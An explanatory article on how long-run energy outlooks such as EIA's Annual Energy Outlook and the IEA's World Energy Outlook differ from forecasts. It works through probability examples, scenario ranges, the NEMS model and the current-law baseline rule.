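# Projections and forecasts in long-run energy modelling: what-if scenarios and best estimates

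## Long-run energy outlooks and the terms they use

A long-run energy outlook is a published set of figures for how a country or the world may produce and use energy over the coming decades. Government agencies, international bodies and companies issue these outlooks, usually once a year, and most now run to 2050. Analysts enter assumptions about laws, population, economic growth and the cost of technology into a computer model, which calculates the supply, demand and prices consistent with them.

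The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, puts battery electric vehicles at about 40% to 46% of the cars and light trucks on American roads in 2050. This is the share EIA's model gives if the tailpipe emission standards that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in 2024 stay in force and many other assumptions hold. EIA is not predicting that almost half the fleet will be electric by then. When it ran the model without those standards, the share in 2050 was about 18%. The two results would contradict each other if both were predictions.

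### Who publishes outlooks, and who relies on them

EIA's Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) covers the United States. The best-known global counterpart is the World Energy Outlook (WEO) of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that oil-importing countries founded in the 1970s. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states, publishes a World Oil Outlook. Several oil companies, including bp, Equinor, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies, also publish outlooks, as do research organisations such as the Institute of Energy Economics, Japan. Academic modelling groups contribute mainly through the scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses.

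The International Energy Forum (IEF), which brings energy-producing and energy-consuming countries together, compares these publications every year. Its latest comparison (IEF, 2026) draws on 14 sources and more than 30 scenarios to 2050. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Raimi, Joiner and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institution Resources for the Future, compares 15 scenarios to 2050 from eight organisations. It converts them to common units and regions, because the originals differ too much in both to compare directly.

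Governments use these figures to make rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Energy Outlook (AEO)* (2020) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency used the AEO to project which facilities an oil and gas rule would affect, and how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used it to set vehicle standards. Members of Congress have cited it in hearings, and some have introduced bills that would require certain analyses to use a particular AEO projection as their baseline. Companies use the AEO to justify investments. Part of its appeal is that there are few alternatives, because running a multi-decade model of the whole US energy system takes a great deal of money and staff.

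### The basic vocabulary

A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, given as a single best estimate or a probability distribution. A *projection* is the result a model gives if a stated set of assumptions holds, with no claim that they will. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* explains EIA's usage in nearly the same way, contrasting "best guesses about the future" with estimates from specified assumptions. Modellers may even base a projection on an assumption they think is false. Namovicz (2022), in *EIA's Annual Energy Outlook scenario development process*, told electricity planners that EIA knows laws and policies will probably change but still builds its main case on current law.

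An *input assumption* is a value, such as the rate of economic growth, that analysts supply to the model from outside. For the main case of the 2026 outlook, EIA took a growth rate of 1.7% a year to 2050 from a commercial economic model. A *scenario* is a coherent set of such assumptions together with the resulting projection.

A *baseline* is the projection that analysts compare the others with. It usually holds current laws fixed and continues known trends. EIA called its baseline the Reference case until 2026, when it became the Counterfactual Baseline case. A *side case* changes one assumption, or a linked group of them, and keeps the rest of the baseline. In the High Economic Growth case, for instance, EIA raises the growth rate from 1.7% to 2.2%. The 18% share for electric cars comes from runs that change a linked group of assumptions. EIA removed the newest vehicle standards, so it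 also had to adjust its assumptions about which models manufacturers would bring out and how fast charging stations would spread.

The people who make and read outlooks do not use these terms very strictly. Namovicz reserved "scenario" for a study that starts from a chosen outcome, such as a zero-carbon economy, and called EIA's own runs "sensitivities". Four years later, the foreword to the 2026 AEO referred to "11 scenarios", meaning the baseline and its ten side cases. EIA's use of "expect" is more confusing, because it writes "we expect natural gas prices to increase through the early 2030s" in the same outlook, which it says contains no predictions. The IEF at one point calls the 33 scenarios in its natural gas comparison "forecasts".

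Such wording makes it easy to mistake a projection for a statement of what the modellers believe will happen. In the 2025 WEO, world oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day in 2050 under the Current Policies Scenario, which the IEA bases on laws and measures already in place. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, wrote that in this scenario the "IEA expects" oil to reach that level, and took this as a sign that the agency's forecasts were moving closer to those of others. In another scenario in the same edition, oil demand levels off at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 and then slowly declines, and the IEA had not said which of the two it expected.

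### Three questions about the future

A common way to sort scenarios comes from futures studies, the academic field concerned with methods for thinking about the future. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) classified scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen (predictive), what can happen (exploratory), or how a specific target can be reached (normative). Amara had already divided futures studies into the study of probable, possible and preferable futures, and Dreborg had described three corresponding modes of thinking and matched each with a method. The method for the normative mode is backcasting, in which the analyst fixes an end state, such as zero net emissions in 2050, and works back to the steps that would lead there.

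Energy agencies have adopted much of this language. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of the 2025 World Energy Outlook, classes the Current Policies Scenario and the Stated Policies Scenario as "exploratory" because both set starting conditions and examine where they lead. It classes the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario as "normative", along with a scenario for universal access to electricity and clean cooking. The 2026 edition, published in November, has the same three main scenarios as the 2025 edition, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*.

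The AEO is harder to classify. It is not normative, because EIA does not start from a desired outcome and ask how to reach it. Whether it is predictive or exploratory depends on how finely one divides the categories. According to a summary by the research group FoAM, Börjeson and colleagues split each class in two and put "what if" scenarios in the predictive class with forecasts. A single AEO case fits that description well, because it shows what would happen under one condition. Together, though, the 11 cases look like an exploration of what can happen. Börjeson and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that one study can contain several types of scenario. Their classes depend on the user's question, so two people who use the same run for different purposes can classify it differently and both be right.

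It can be hard to tell whether a scenario in a company outlook is close to a forecast. Raimi and colleagues group scenarios by their treatment of policy. Some assume no new policies, and others are built around a climate target. Between these are "evolving policies" scenarios, in which policies and technologies follow recent trends or the expert views of the team that wrote the outlook. If the team chose its assumptions because it found them likely, the result is close to a forecast, whatever the outlook calls it. Readers can find out only by looking up why the team chose those assumptions.

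### Forecasts and projections from the same agencies

EIA publishes both forecasts and projections, and it traces them to one sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. There, Congress called in 1976 for an annual report on how much energy the country uses and produces, with "trends and forecasts under various assumptions" for the short, medium and long term. To meet this requirement, EIA publishes a monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook (STEO), which forecasts up to two years ahead, while the AEO contains only projections, each based on stated assumptions.

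EIA made this division itself. Congress wrote "forecasts" for every time span, and a long-term forecast "under various assumptions" is roughly what EIA now calls a projection. The legal basis is also a little more complicated than the AEO's footnote suggests. In the STEO, EIA cites a neighbouring paragraph on periodic reports about current supply and consumption. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code's *Office of Energy Information and Analysis*, the provisions for an annual report to Congress lapsed in May 2000, but EIA still cites them as the basis for the AEO.

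Events in 2026 showed how the two products differ. In February, EIA (2026) forecast that Brent crude, the main international oil price benchmark, would average $58 a barrel that year, because the world was producing more oil than it used. From March, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, forced Middle Eastern producers to cut output, by as much as 10.9 million barrels a day in May. By October, EIA had raised its forecast to $96 in the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

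| STEO edition | Brent in 2026 | Brent in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $58 | $53 |
| September 2026 | $91 | $74 |
| October 2026 | $96 | $84 |
| November 2026 | $97 | $86 |

EIA released the AEO in April, during the crisis, with Brent below $70 a barrel through 2030. That price is in 2025 dollars, but a year or two of inflation is far too little to close the gap. The price is lower because in most AEO cases EIA considers only events, laws and regulations up to December 2025, which leaves out the crisis. The AEO price therefore shows where oil would go from the conditions of that December. It would be a poor guide for an airline buying fuel in 2027, and EIA publishes the STEO for such near-term uses.

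The STEO also depends on assumptions. In October, EIA assumed that oil flows from the Middle East would remain constrained until the end of the year, and that convoys and bypass routes would then help exports recover. It finalised its inputs on October 1, so the forecast did not account for the G7 countries' October 2 announcement about extra oil supplies. But EIA adopts the STEO's assumptions as its own view of what is coming, and replaces them a month later if events turn out differently.

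The IEA follows a similar pattern. It says that none of the WEO scenarios "is a forecast", while its monthly Oil Market Report forecasts demand for the current year and the next. Its yearly report on renewables looks about five years ahead and presents its main case as a forecast. OPEC also publishes both a monthly report and a long-run outlook. The IEF compared the short-term forecasts from January 2026 for world oil demand that year, which were 105.0 million barrels a day from the IEA, 106.5 million from OPEC and 104.8 million from EIA. Within about a year, these forecasts can be checked against actual demand to see which was closest. By November, EIA had lowered its forecast to 102.4 million. The long-run scenarios changed much less in response to the same crisis. Evans reports that the main ones in the 2026 WEO barely changed from the previous edition.

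### Why a longer horizon favours projections

Most of the equipment that will burn fuel or use electricity two years from now already exists. EIA puts the average time a new vehicle stays on the road at 18 to 28 years, depending on its type and use, so even a sharp change in what people buy changes the fleet only slowly. Laws also tend to stay the same over two years, or change in ways already under discussion. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the weather, the economy and shocks like the one of 2026. These can ruin a forecast, as the February oil price shows, but the forecaster still knows most of the system they will affect.

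By 2050, nearly all of today's cars and many of today's power plants will be gone, and several Congresses and presidents will have had the chance to change energy policy. EIA (2016) called policy an especially complicated assumption because later legislation alters timetables, executive departments reinterpret rules, and federal, state and local measures interact in ways that are hard to foresee. The agency said that its baseline generally shows gradual technological improvement and that it does not try to identify disruptive inventions or their timing. Energy prices depend on both policy and technology, and in turn affect what people build.

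Small differences in growth rates also add up over decades. The IEF compared the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, where world energy demand grows by about 1% a year, with the Net Zero scenario, where it shrinks by about 0.5% a year. Both start from roughly 310 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, a unit that measures all fuels by their energy content. If *g* is the annual growth rate, demand after *t* years is 310 × (1 + *g*)^*t*. The gap between the two paths is about 5 million barrels a day after one year and about 47 million after ten. By 2050 it reaches about 126 million in the published scenarios, more than the world's oil demand today. Not knowing which growth rate is right therefore matters little for a one-year forecast, but it leaves open whether the energy system in 2050 will be much larger than today's or smaller.

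A forecast for 2050 is still possible, but its author would have to judge how likely each change in the law is and defend those judgements in public. That is awkward for a company or a university group, and it conflicts with EIA's role. The agency neither formulates nor advocates policy, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it therefore does not consider itself in a position to assume what Congress or the states may enact. A projection lets EIA calculate what a law would do without making that assumption. For example, EIA finds that Americans would use about 3 million barrels a day more liquid fuel in 2050 without the newest vehicle standards than with them. That comparison can be useful to a legislator even if actual fuel use matches neither projection.

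## How a conditional projection differs from a forecast

Turning a projection into a forecast requires considering the other sets of assumptions that might come true and judging how likely each one is. Probability notation expresses the difference exactly.

### The two formulas

Let y be the outcome of interest, such as US energy demand in 2050, and let xᵢ be one complete set of assumptions about population, incomes, laws and so on. A projection is then

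p(y | xᵢ)

which reads "the probability of y given xᵢ". Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, use this notation for epidemics, where y might be the number of people who end up in hospital and xᵢ the share of the population that gets vaccinated. EIA's model is deterministic, as Namovicz told planners, so each run of it produces a single number and not a spread of possible outcomes.

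A forecast has no xᵢ on the left-hand side:

p(y) = Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ) p(xᵢ)

The forecaster multiplies the projection for each set of assumptions xᵢ by the probability p(xᵢ) that those assumptions come true, then adds up the results. Namovicz similarly called a forecast an "unconditional statement" that accounts for uncertainty by placing probabilities on assumptions or outcomes. EIA publishes projections for 11 sets of assumptions but no probabilities for them.

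The sum works only if the sets of assumptions do not overlap and together cover everything that could happen, which is rarely true of published scenarios. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to the baseline forecast and alternative scenarios that US Federal Reserve staff give policymakers. They found that neither the December 2007 set, which looked ahead to the year of the financial crisis, nor the December 2018 set included a scenario for a very severe downturn. Reweighting the existing scenarios does little to account for a future that none of them describes, so Adrian and colleagues add a deliberately wide "backstop" distribution to cover the probability that the scenarios miss. Part of the problem is that alternative scenarios tend to stay close to the baseline. *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and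 Mixture Synthesis* (2026), which applies similar methods to forecasts of US growth in 2021, describes them as typically just shifting the baseline forecast up or down.

A forecast is called unconditional when it does not depend on any future input taking a particular value. It still depends on past data and on a model that may be wrong. *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs*, a set of slides on a type of statistical model common in economics, derives the unconditional forecast "conditional on past realizations", meaning the data up to the present.

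### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast falls between a conditional projection and a forecast. Its author claims that if x happens, y will follow in the world, not only in the model. The author takes no position on whether x will happen, but must accept that the forecast was wrong if x happens and y does not.

A bare projection commits its author to less than a forecast does. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* notes that population projections depend on the levels of fertility, mortality and immigration that the modellers choose, and that a projection remains valid even when those assumptions fail, unless there is a computational error. On this view a projection is arithmetic, which events cannot refute. The course notes *Population projections* compare a projection to a valid argument in logic, whose conclusion is true if its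 premises are true, although the premises may be false.

EIA's Reference case is a conditional forecast as well as a projection. Namovicz called it "our best assessment of the impact of implementing current laws", given the agency's understanding of markets. If Congress and the regulators left the law unchanged and the economy grew as EIA assumed, a large error would therefore be evidence against the model.

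A conditional projection is hard to check because its condition almost never holds exactly. Howerton and Lessler give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel, and then sees a rise of 3%. Anyone who compares the projected and actual earnings has to separate the error caused by the wrong travel figure from the error caused by a faulty model.

Economists routinely make conditional forecasts. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) contains five, each of which fixes the future path of a variable, such as an interest rate or the number of bank failures, and works out what happens to the rest of the economy. In *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?* (2025), the fixed paths are greenhouse gas emissions and the outcome is temperature. That paper also shows that a path alone may not define the condition well enough, because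 the forecast can depend on which shocks produce the path. The modeller can let any of the model's shocks produce it, or allow only some of them to depart from their usual behaviour.

A projection that assumes oil at $100 a barrel is incomplete until the modeller explains why the price is high. A war might have closed a shipping route, or a booming world economy might have raised demand for fuel. Factories would probably use less electricity in the first case and more in the second.

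Institutions differ in what they mean by a baseline. The European Central Bank uses "central forecast" and "baseline projection" for the same thing, while EIA says its baseline "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases". The United Nations' demographic dictionary, quoted in the course notes, defines a population forecast as a projection whose assumptions are thought to give a realistic picture of the probable future.

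That definition suggests a shortcut, which is to run the model once with the most realistic set of assumptions instead of weighing every possible set. Whether this gives the right answer depends on the inputs.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that energy demand in 2050, relative to today, is

population × income per person × energy intensity

where energy intensity is the amount of energy used per unit of income. Each input is a multiple of its present value and can take one of three values.

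| Input | Low (probability 1/4) | Middle (probability 1/2) | High (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Income per person | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Energy intensity | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The inputs are independent, so knowing one of them reveals nothing about the others. There are 27 possible combinations.

Using the middle value of every input gives 1.10 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.99, or demand 1% below today's. The probability that all three inputs take their middle values is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of the run's assumptions turns out to be wrong. If every input is low, demand falls to 0.68 of today's level, and if every input is high, it rises to 1.37. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 1/64.

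The shortcut works so far, since the expected value, found by weighting all 27 outcomes by their probabilities, is also 0.99. The two values match because the inputs are independent, each is symmetric around its middle value, and the model only multiplies them.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the legislature will pass a law that cuts energy intensity by a further 20%. With the law, expected demand is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. The forecast has to include both possibilities:

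0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.792 = 0.891

A modeller who assumes current law still reports 0.99, about 11% above the expected value, because a current-law run treats the possible law as having zero probability. The model contains no error, and 0.99 is still the right expected value if the law fails. The chance that demand ends up below 0.99 was 45% before the law became a possibility and is now 70%.

Baselines that assume current law can miss in either direction when policy changes. Legislatures sometimes tighten energy policy, and current-law runs then tend to come out too high. For the 2026 AEO, a loosening was more likely. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed repealing its greenhouse gas standards for power plants in June 2025, but EIA kept the standards in the baseline and removed them only in a side case.

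### Mean, median and most likely outcome

The "expected", "middle" and "most likely" cases can differ, though people often use all three terms for the central run of an outlook. The expected value, or mean, is the probability-weighted average. The middle value, or median, is the one that demand is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The most likely value, or mode, is the one with the highest probability. In the example, all three are equal until the law is introduced.

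| | No law possible | 50% chance of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Run on middle inputs and current law | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Median | 0.99 | about 0.87 |
| Most likely value | 0.99 (1 chance in 8) | 0.99 and 0.79 (1 chance in 16 each) |

When the possibility of the law passing is included, the current-law run is above both the mean and the median. It ties for the most likely value only because the law has exactly a 50% chance of passing. At 60%, the most likely value would be 0.79. The mean is 0.891, a demand that no combination of inputs produces exactly. It therefore describes any particular future poorly, but it is a sensible figure for someone who wants small errors on average.

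The single number a forecaster should report depends on the consequences of being wrong. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that anyone who asks for a single number has to specify either the statistic they want or how they will penalise errors. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the mean is the best answer, and if it grows in proportion to the size of the error, the median is. A grid operator for whom a shortage is much worse than spare capacity should ask for a demand forecast well above both the mean and the median.

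The most likely value, or mode, is harder to evaluate. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) notes that the Bank of England's Inflation Report has featured the mean, the median and the mode. But unless the possible distributions are restricted, no scoring rule for continuous quantities makes reporting the mode always a forecaster's best strategy. An agency's figure for the "most likely" demand in 2050 would therefore be difficult to grade even in principle.

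The shortcut can also fail without any new law, for example when inputs are correlated. Suppose that richer households replace old equipment sooner, so that high income always comes with low energy intensity, and low income with high intensity. The extremes of 0.68 and 1.37 then become impossible, demand stays between 0.89 and 1.05, and the mean falls to 0.98. If high income instead always came with high intensity, the probability of each original extreme would rise from 1/16 to 1/4. The run on middle inputs gives 0.99 in all these cases, so it cannot show which is true.

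In the Low Economic Growth case of the 2026 AEO, EIA assumes that population grows by 0.1% a year instead of 0.3%, and labour productivity by 1.4% instead of 1.9%. To put a probability on that case, a reader would need to know how often slow population growth and slow productivity growth occur together.

When a model does more than multiply its inputs, running it on average inputs may not give the average result. Suppose income grows by either 1% or 3% a year for 25 years, with equal probability. Growth at the average rate of 2% would multiply income by 1.64. But growth at 1% multiplies it by 1.28 and growth at 3% by 2.09, which average 1.69. Thresholds have larger effects. If a company will build a wind farm only when gas costs more than $5, and gas is equally likely to cost $3 or $6, a run at the average price of $4.50 shows no wind farm, although there is an even chance that the company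 will build one. A large energy model contains many decisions like this.

### Why a range across scenarios is not a prediction interval

A prediction interval has a stated probability of containing the outcome. Outlooks often include high and low cases, but these do not by themselves establish such a probability. Readers may still take the range between them as where the future will probably fall, and in population work modellers sometimes intend this. The National Academies describe high and low series that modellers choose to "bracket" the likely futures.

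Suppose the agency in the example publishes the run on middle inputs plus six side cases, each of which moves one input to its low or high value. The results range from 0.825 to 1.155. If no new law is possible, demand has a 75% chance of landing in this range. The agency did not choose that percentage, and different side cases would change it. If there is a 50% chance of the law, demand has only a 57% chance of landing in the same range. Running every combination of inputs would widen the range to 0.68 to 1.37, but about 9% of outcomes would still fall outside it when the law is possible.

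The number of runs that agree on an outcome also does not show how probable it is. Namovicz showed a chart of natural gas prices from the 2022 AEO in which most of the cases "cluster tightly around the Reference case", while a few outliers create a very wide range. Many side cases change something that has little effect on the price of gas, such as the cost of renewables, so they would cluster however uncertain the gas price was. Namovicz also suggested that users may see the "range and distribution of outcomes" in the cases. The cases that EIA ran do give a range, but a distribution would require probabilities.

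### What the difference between two runs can show

One might object that a projection with no probability attached gives no information about the future. An opinion piece in the South African outlet Daily Maverick goes further, arguing that economists who call something a scenario rather than a forecast are escaping accountability for their errors, and that the distinction is "meaningless" because all economic forecasts are conditional.

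The complaint about accountability is partly justified, because an author who can always blame the assumptions never has to admit a mistake. The National Academies recommend comparing population projections with actual outcomes for a related reason. Users often treat the projections as unconditional forecasts, however they are labelled. A single run also doesn't show whether demand is likely to rise or fall.

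The distinction still matters. In the example, a planner who mistakes the current-law run for a forecast will prepare for 11% too much demand. If the agency publishes results both with and without the law, readers can supply the missing probability themselves, so people who disagree about whether the law will pass can use the same two runs. Expected demand is 0.99 × (1 − 0.2q), where q is the chance that the law passes. Someone who puts the chance at 10% gets 0.97, and someone who puts it at 90% gets 0.81.

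Comparing the two runs also shows the effect of the law, much more precisely than either run shows the level of demand. Without the law, demand could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.37 times today's level, but the law reduces it by exactly 20% in all 27 combinations of inputs. The saving is therefore between 0.14 and 0.27 of today's demand. If the modeller has overestimated population by 5%, both runs are 5% too high and the percentage saving is unaffected.

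Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, worked out when errors in two projections cancel if one is subtracted from the other. In their simplest model, the outcome depends on a policy variable with coefficient β, on the outcome's own previous value and on random noise. If a government shifts the policy variable by δ, the projected outcome one period later changes by β × δ. The noise, the starting value and any other influence that the policy leaves unchanged all cancel, even if the starting value was measured badly. Economists often report results as differences of this kind. In *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables*, for instance, the response to a shock is the conditional forecast minus the unconditional one.

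Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982), in *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, cite the common argument that policy models exist to provide insights and not "precise-looking projections". They add that students of energy policy thought a preoccupation with detailed results had reduced the models' influence on decisions. Joseph DeCarolis, then head of EIA, told an audience at MIT, "Whatever you do, don't start believing the numbers" (Hennick, 2025, *The role of modeling in the energy transition*). EIA now describes the assumptions of its baseline as an "experimental control". Like the untreated group in a drug trial, a baseline can be useful for comparison even if its assumptions will not hold.

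Measuring a difference properly requires comparing runs that share the same underlying conditions. In the example, the range is 0.68 to 1.37 without the law and 0.55 to 1.09 with it. Subtracting the low end of one range from the high end of the other compares a world of high population and income with one of low population and income, so it wrongly suggests that the law could raise demand by 0.41 or cut it by 0.82.

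*Robust Scenario Interpretation from Multi-model Prediction Efforts* (Lu and Srivastava, 2022) addresses this problem in COVID-19 projections. Modelling teams had submitted a separate distribution of cases and deaths for each vaccination scenario, without recording which outcomes in one scenario corresponded to which in another. Lu and Srivastava bounded the effect of vaccination by assuming that hidden factors, such as a more contagious variant, push the results of every scenario in the same direction. Outcomes can then be paired by rank, with the worst in one scenario matched to the worst in the other. They concede that this assumption is strong, so they relaxed it by measuring how far each model's scenarios disagreed before the vaccination decision took effect, when the scenarios should have matched, and widening the bounds accordingly.

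Comparing two runs cancels only the errors that they share. Hendry and Pretis describe two ways in which a policy can introduce an error into one run alone. One is that the policy may change other inputs. For example, they estimated that more variable temperatures in Indonesia would lower annual growth in farm output by 1.7 percentage points if rainfall stayed the same. But in the Indonesian data, more variable temperatures go with less rain, and allowing for that link raised the estimated loss to 2.6 points.

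The policy may also change how people behave, and so alter the relationships in the model. Hendry and Pretis simulated an economy in which the private sector completely offsets a policy. The model, fitted to earlier data, showed a clear and apparently significant effect, although the true effect was close to zero. They compare this to the illegal parties and travel that undermined lockdowns during the pandemic. A milder version could easily occur in the energy example. If more efficient equipment makes heating and driving cheaper, so that people use 5% more of both, the law reduces demand by 16% instead of 20%.

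They also found that comparing two runs adds no evidence that a policy works. In their linear model, the difference between the runs is statistically significant whenever the estimated coefficient β is, regardless of the size of the policy shift. A wide gap between two lines on a chart may reflect only a large assumed change in policy. Evidence that the policy works has to come from the data and research behind the model.

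When EIA ran its model without the newest vehicle standards, it also adjusted inputs linked to them. In the baseline, new electric models and charging stations follow plans that companies and governments have already announced. In the case without the standards, EIA made both depend on how many electric vehicles people buy. If it had kept the announced plans, the run would have included chargers and car models that companies might no longer have had reason to build under the weaker rules, and it would probably have understated the effect of dropping the standards.

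## How a baseline projection is built from current laws and trends

EIA calculates its baseline and all its side cases with the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), which it first used for the 1994 outlook. NEMS consists of linked modules that each cover one part of the energy system. Four calculate energy use in homes, commercial buildings, industry and transport. Others represent the supply of oil, natural gas, coal and renewable energy. "Conversion" modules represent the power stations, refineries and hydrogen plants that turn one form of energy into another. According to EIA's *Integrating Module of the National Energy Modeling System* (2025), energy markets differ too much for one method to suit them all, so each module can use its own.

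The modules mainly exchange prices and quantities. For example, a demand module uses the price of gas in New England to calculate how much gas households there would burn, and a supply module uses that quantity to calculate the price. Each module needs the other's result, so the model searches for prices and quantities that agree. Analysts have to supply the values that no module calculates before the model can run.

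### Values that come from outside the model

To project population, EIA starts with the number of people of each age and sex, then adds births and immigrants and subtracts deaths for each year. According to EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), net immigration up to 2030 comes from the Congressional Budget Office, while birth rates, death rates and later immigration come from the Census Bureau's 2023 projections. The projected population grows by 0.26% a year to 2050.

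The economic inputs come from the August 2025 version of S&P Global Market Intelligence's model. In the baseline, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until 2040 and by 1.5% a year in the 2040s. Labour productivity keeps rising at the same rate as between 2000 and 2025. NEMS cannot raise or lower economic growth in small steps, so EIA can choose only among three growth scenarios that S&P developed.

The world oil price is partly an input to the model and partly a result. EIA gives the model a price path for Brent crude, which in the baseline falls from $69 a barrel in 2025 to $53 in 2026 and then climbs to $87 by 2050. EIA uses this path to calibrate a supply curve, which shows how much crude oil the world would produce at each price. The curve stays fixed in the baseline, but in the side cases the model shifts it if American production or consumption differs from what EIA expected at that price.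 In the side case without the newest vehicle standards, for instance, Americans use more oil and the price rises to $95 in 2050.

For the cost of new power plants, EIA starts from estimates that the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy prepared in 2024. In 2026 it raised the cost of simple gas turbines by about 40%, and of combined-cycle gas plants, which also use the turbine's waste heat, by about 20%, because turbines, materials and labour had become scarce. NEMS calculates the costs for later years from a learning curve:

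cost = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the total capacity built so far and *a* fixes the starting cost. Each time *C* doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), known as the learning rate. EIA sets this rate as an input to the model. For solar panels it is 20% for the first doubling and 10% for each of the next five, while for onshore wind, a more mature technology, it is 1%. The model then calculates how much capacity American companies build, and therefore how far costs fall.

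| | Supplied from outside | Solved by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | S&P growth scenario | Effect of energy markets on growth |
| Population | Birth and death rates, immigration | Nothing, because population does not respond to energy prices |
| Oil | Brent price path, size of US resources | US production, imports and exports |
| Power plants | Starting costs, learning rates | Plants built and retired, later costs |
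| Energy use | Efficiency standards, available equipment | Consumption and delivered prices by fuel, region and sector |

EIA's *AEO Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes the oil price paths and economic projections as "externally developed", so an error in the baseline's oil price may come from the path that EIA fed into the model rather than from the model's equations.

### How the model finds a solution

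NEMS solves one year at a time with the Gauss-Seidel method. Each module takes the latest trial values from the others, solves its own part and passes the results on. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that buyers want 130 − 5*P* billion cubic feet of gas a day at a price of *P* dollars, and that producers need a price of 1 + 0.03*Q* dollars to supply *Q* billion cubic feet a day. The model starts with a trial price of $4.

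| Pass | Demand at the previous price | Price needed to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $4.000 |
| 1 | 110.0 | $4.300 |
| 2 | 108.5 | $4.255 |
| 3 | 108.7 | $4.262 |

After each pass, the model divides the change in every value by the average of its old and new levels. The solution has converged when all the results are below a tolerance, typically about 1% for regional values and less for national economic ones. In the example, demand still changes by 1.4% in the second pass, but both numbers change by only about 0.2% in the third. NEMS then makes one more pass to check that the solution is stable and moves on to the next year.

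Real energy markets do not always respond smoothly to prices. The electricity and refinery modules calculate the cheapest way to meet demand, so a tiny change in price can switch output from one kind of plant to another. The trial values may then jump back and forth between two points. Analysts can dampen each change to help the values settle, but sometimes no amount of damping works. If the model reaches its limit on the number of passes, it lists the values that have not settled and moves on to the next year. Published figures are therefore approximate solutions, although the remaining gaps are normally small compared with the uncertainty about 2050.

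The economy is part of the same loop. Higher energy prices can slow economic growth, and slower growth reduces energy demand. In each case, EIA feeds its energy results back into the S&P model and repeats the exchange until both models' results are stable.

Modelling investment decisions also requires expected future prices. A company considering a gas plant in 2030, for example, cares about gas prices in 2045, which the model has not yet calculated. For the expected price, NEMS can use the current price, extend the trend of the past few years, or use the 2045 price from an earlier run. The last option, called perfect foresight, requires running the model through the whole period repeatedly, usually four or more times, until the prices companies expect match the prices they get. EIA grades the match from A (an average change of 0.5% or less between runs) to F (15% or more).

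EIA uses these rules to imitate how companies plan, not to find the best path for the country. NEMS works forward from present conditions and announced policies.

### The current-law rule

The most important outside input is the law. For the 2026 baseline, EIA used federal and state laws and regulations in force as of December 2025. EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) lists them, from a 1987 act on appliance efficiency to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. EIA leaves out proposed laws and rules, as well as parts of enacted laws that Congress has not funded or that still lack implementing regulations.

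A baseline projection assumes that a measure with an end date expires on schedule. Under the 2025 act, wind and solar plants must enter service by 2027 to receive certain tax credits, so the model does not apply those credits to later plants. Such dates can visibly change the projected trends. In most cases of the 2026 outlook, carbon dioxide capture by companies peaks around 2040 and then falls rapidly as another tax credit expires. Latitude Media quotes DeCarolis as saying that emissions in the 2025 edition "tend to flat-line around 2040" as credits expire and energy demand grows.

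The baseline can serve as an experimental control because it holds current laws fixed. If it already included EIA's guess about a bill, adding the bill would show only part of its effect. In the earlier worked example, the law cut energy demand by 20%, but demand with the law was only 11% below the forecast, because the forecast already allowed for the law's possible passage. Anyone who used the forecast as the control would miss almost half of the law's effect.

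EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) concedes that some readers may find the rule unsatisfying "because policy rarely remains static for long periods", but argues that without a fixed point of comparison they would lose information about the effect of new assumptions.

The drawback, as the same example showed, is that a current-law baseline can differ from a best estimate. Readers can often tell in advance in which direction it will differ. If a tax credit is about to lapse and Congress usually renews it, the baseline will probably show too little of whatever the credit supports. The federal tax credit for home solar systems has caused errors in both directions.

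| Law | Last year of the home solar credit |
|---|---|
| Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2016 | 2021 |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 | 2023 |
| Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 | 2034 |
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 | 2025 |

A baseline that followed either of the first two laws ended the credit too early, and one that followed the Inflation Reduction Act kept it nine years too long. EIA has sometimes run extra cases to measure how such end dates affect its projections. *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) included one case that removed the end dates from existing energy policies and another that also extended measures such as vehicle and appliance standards.

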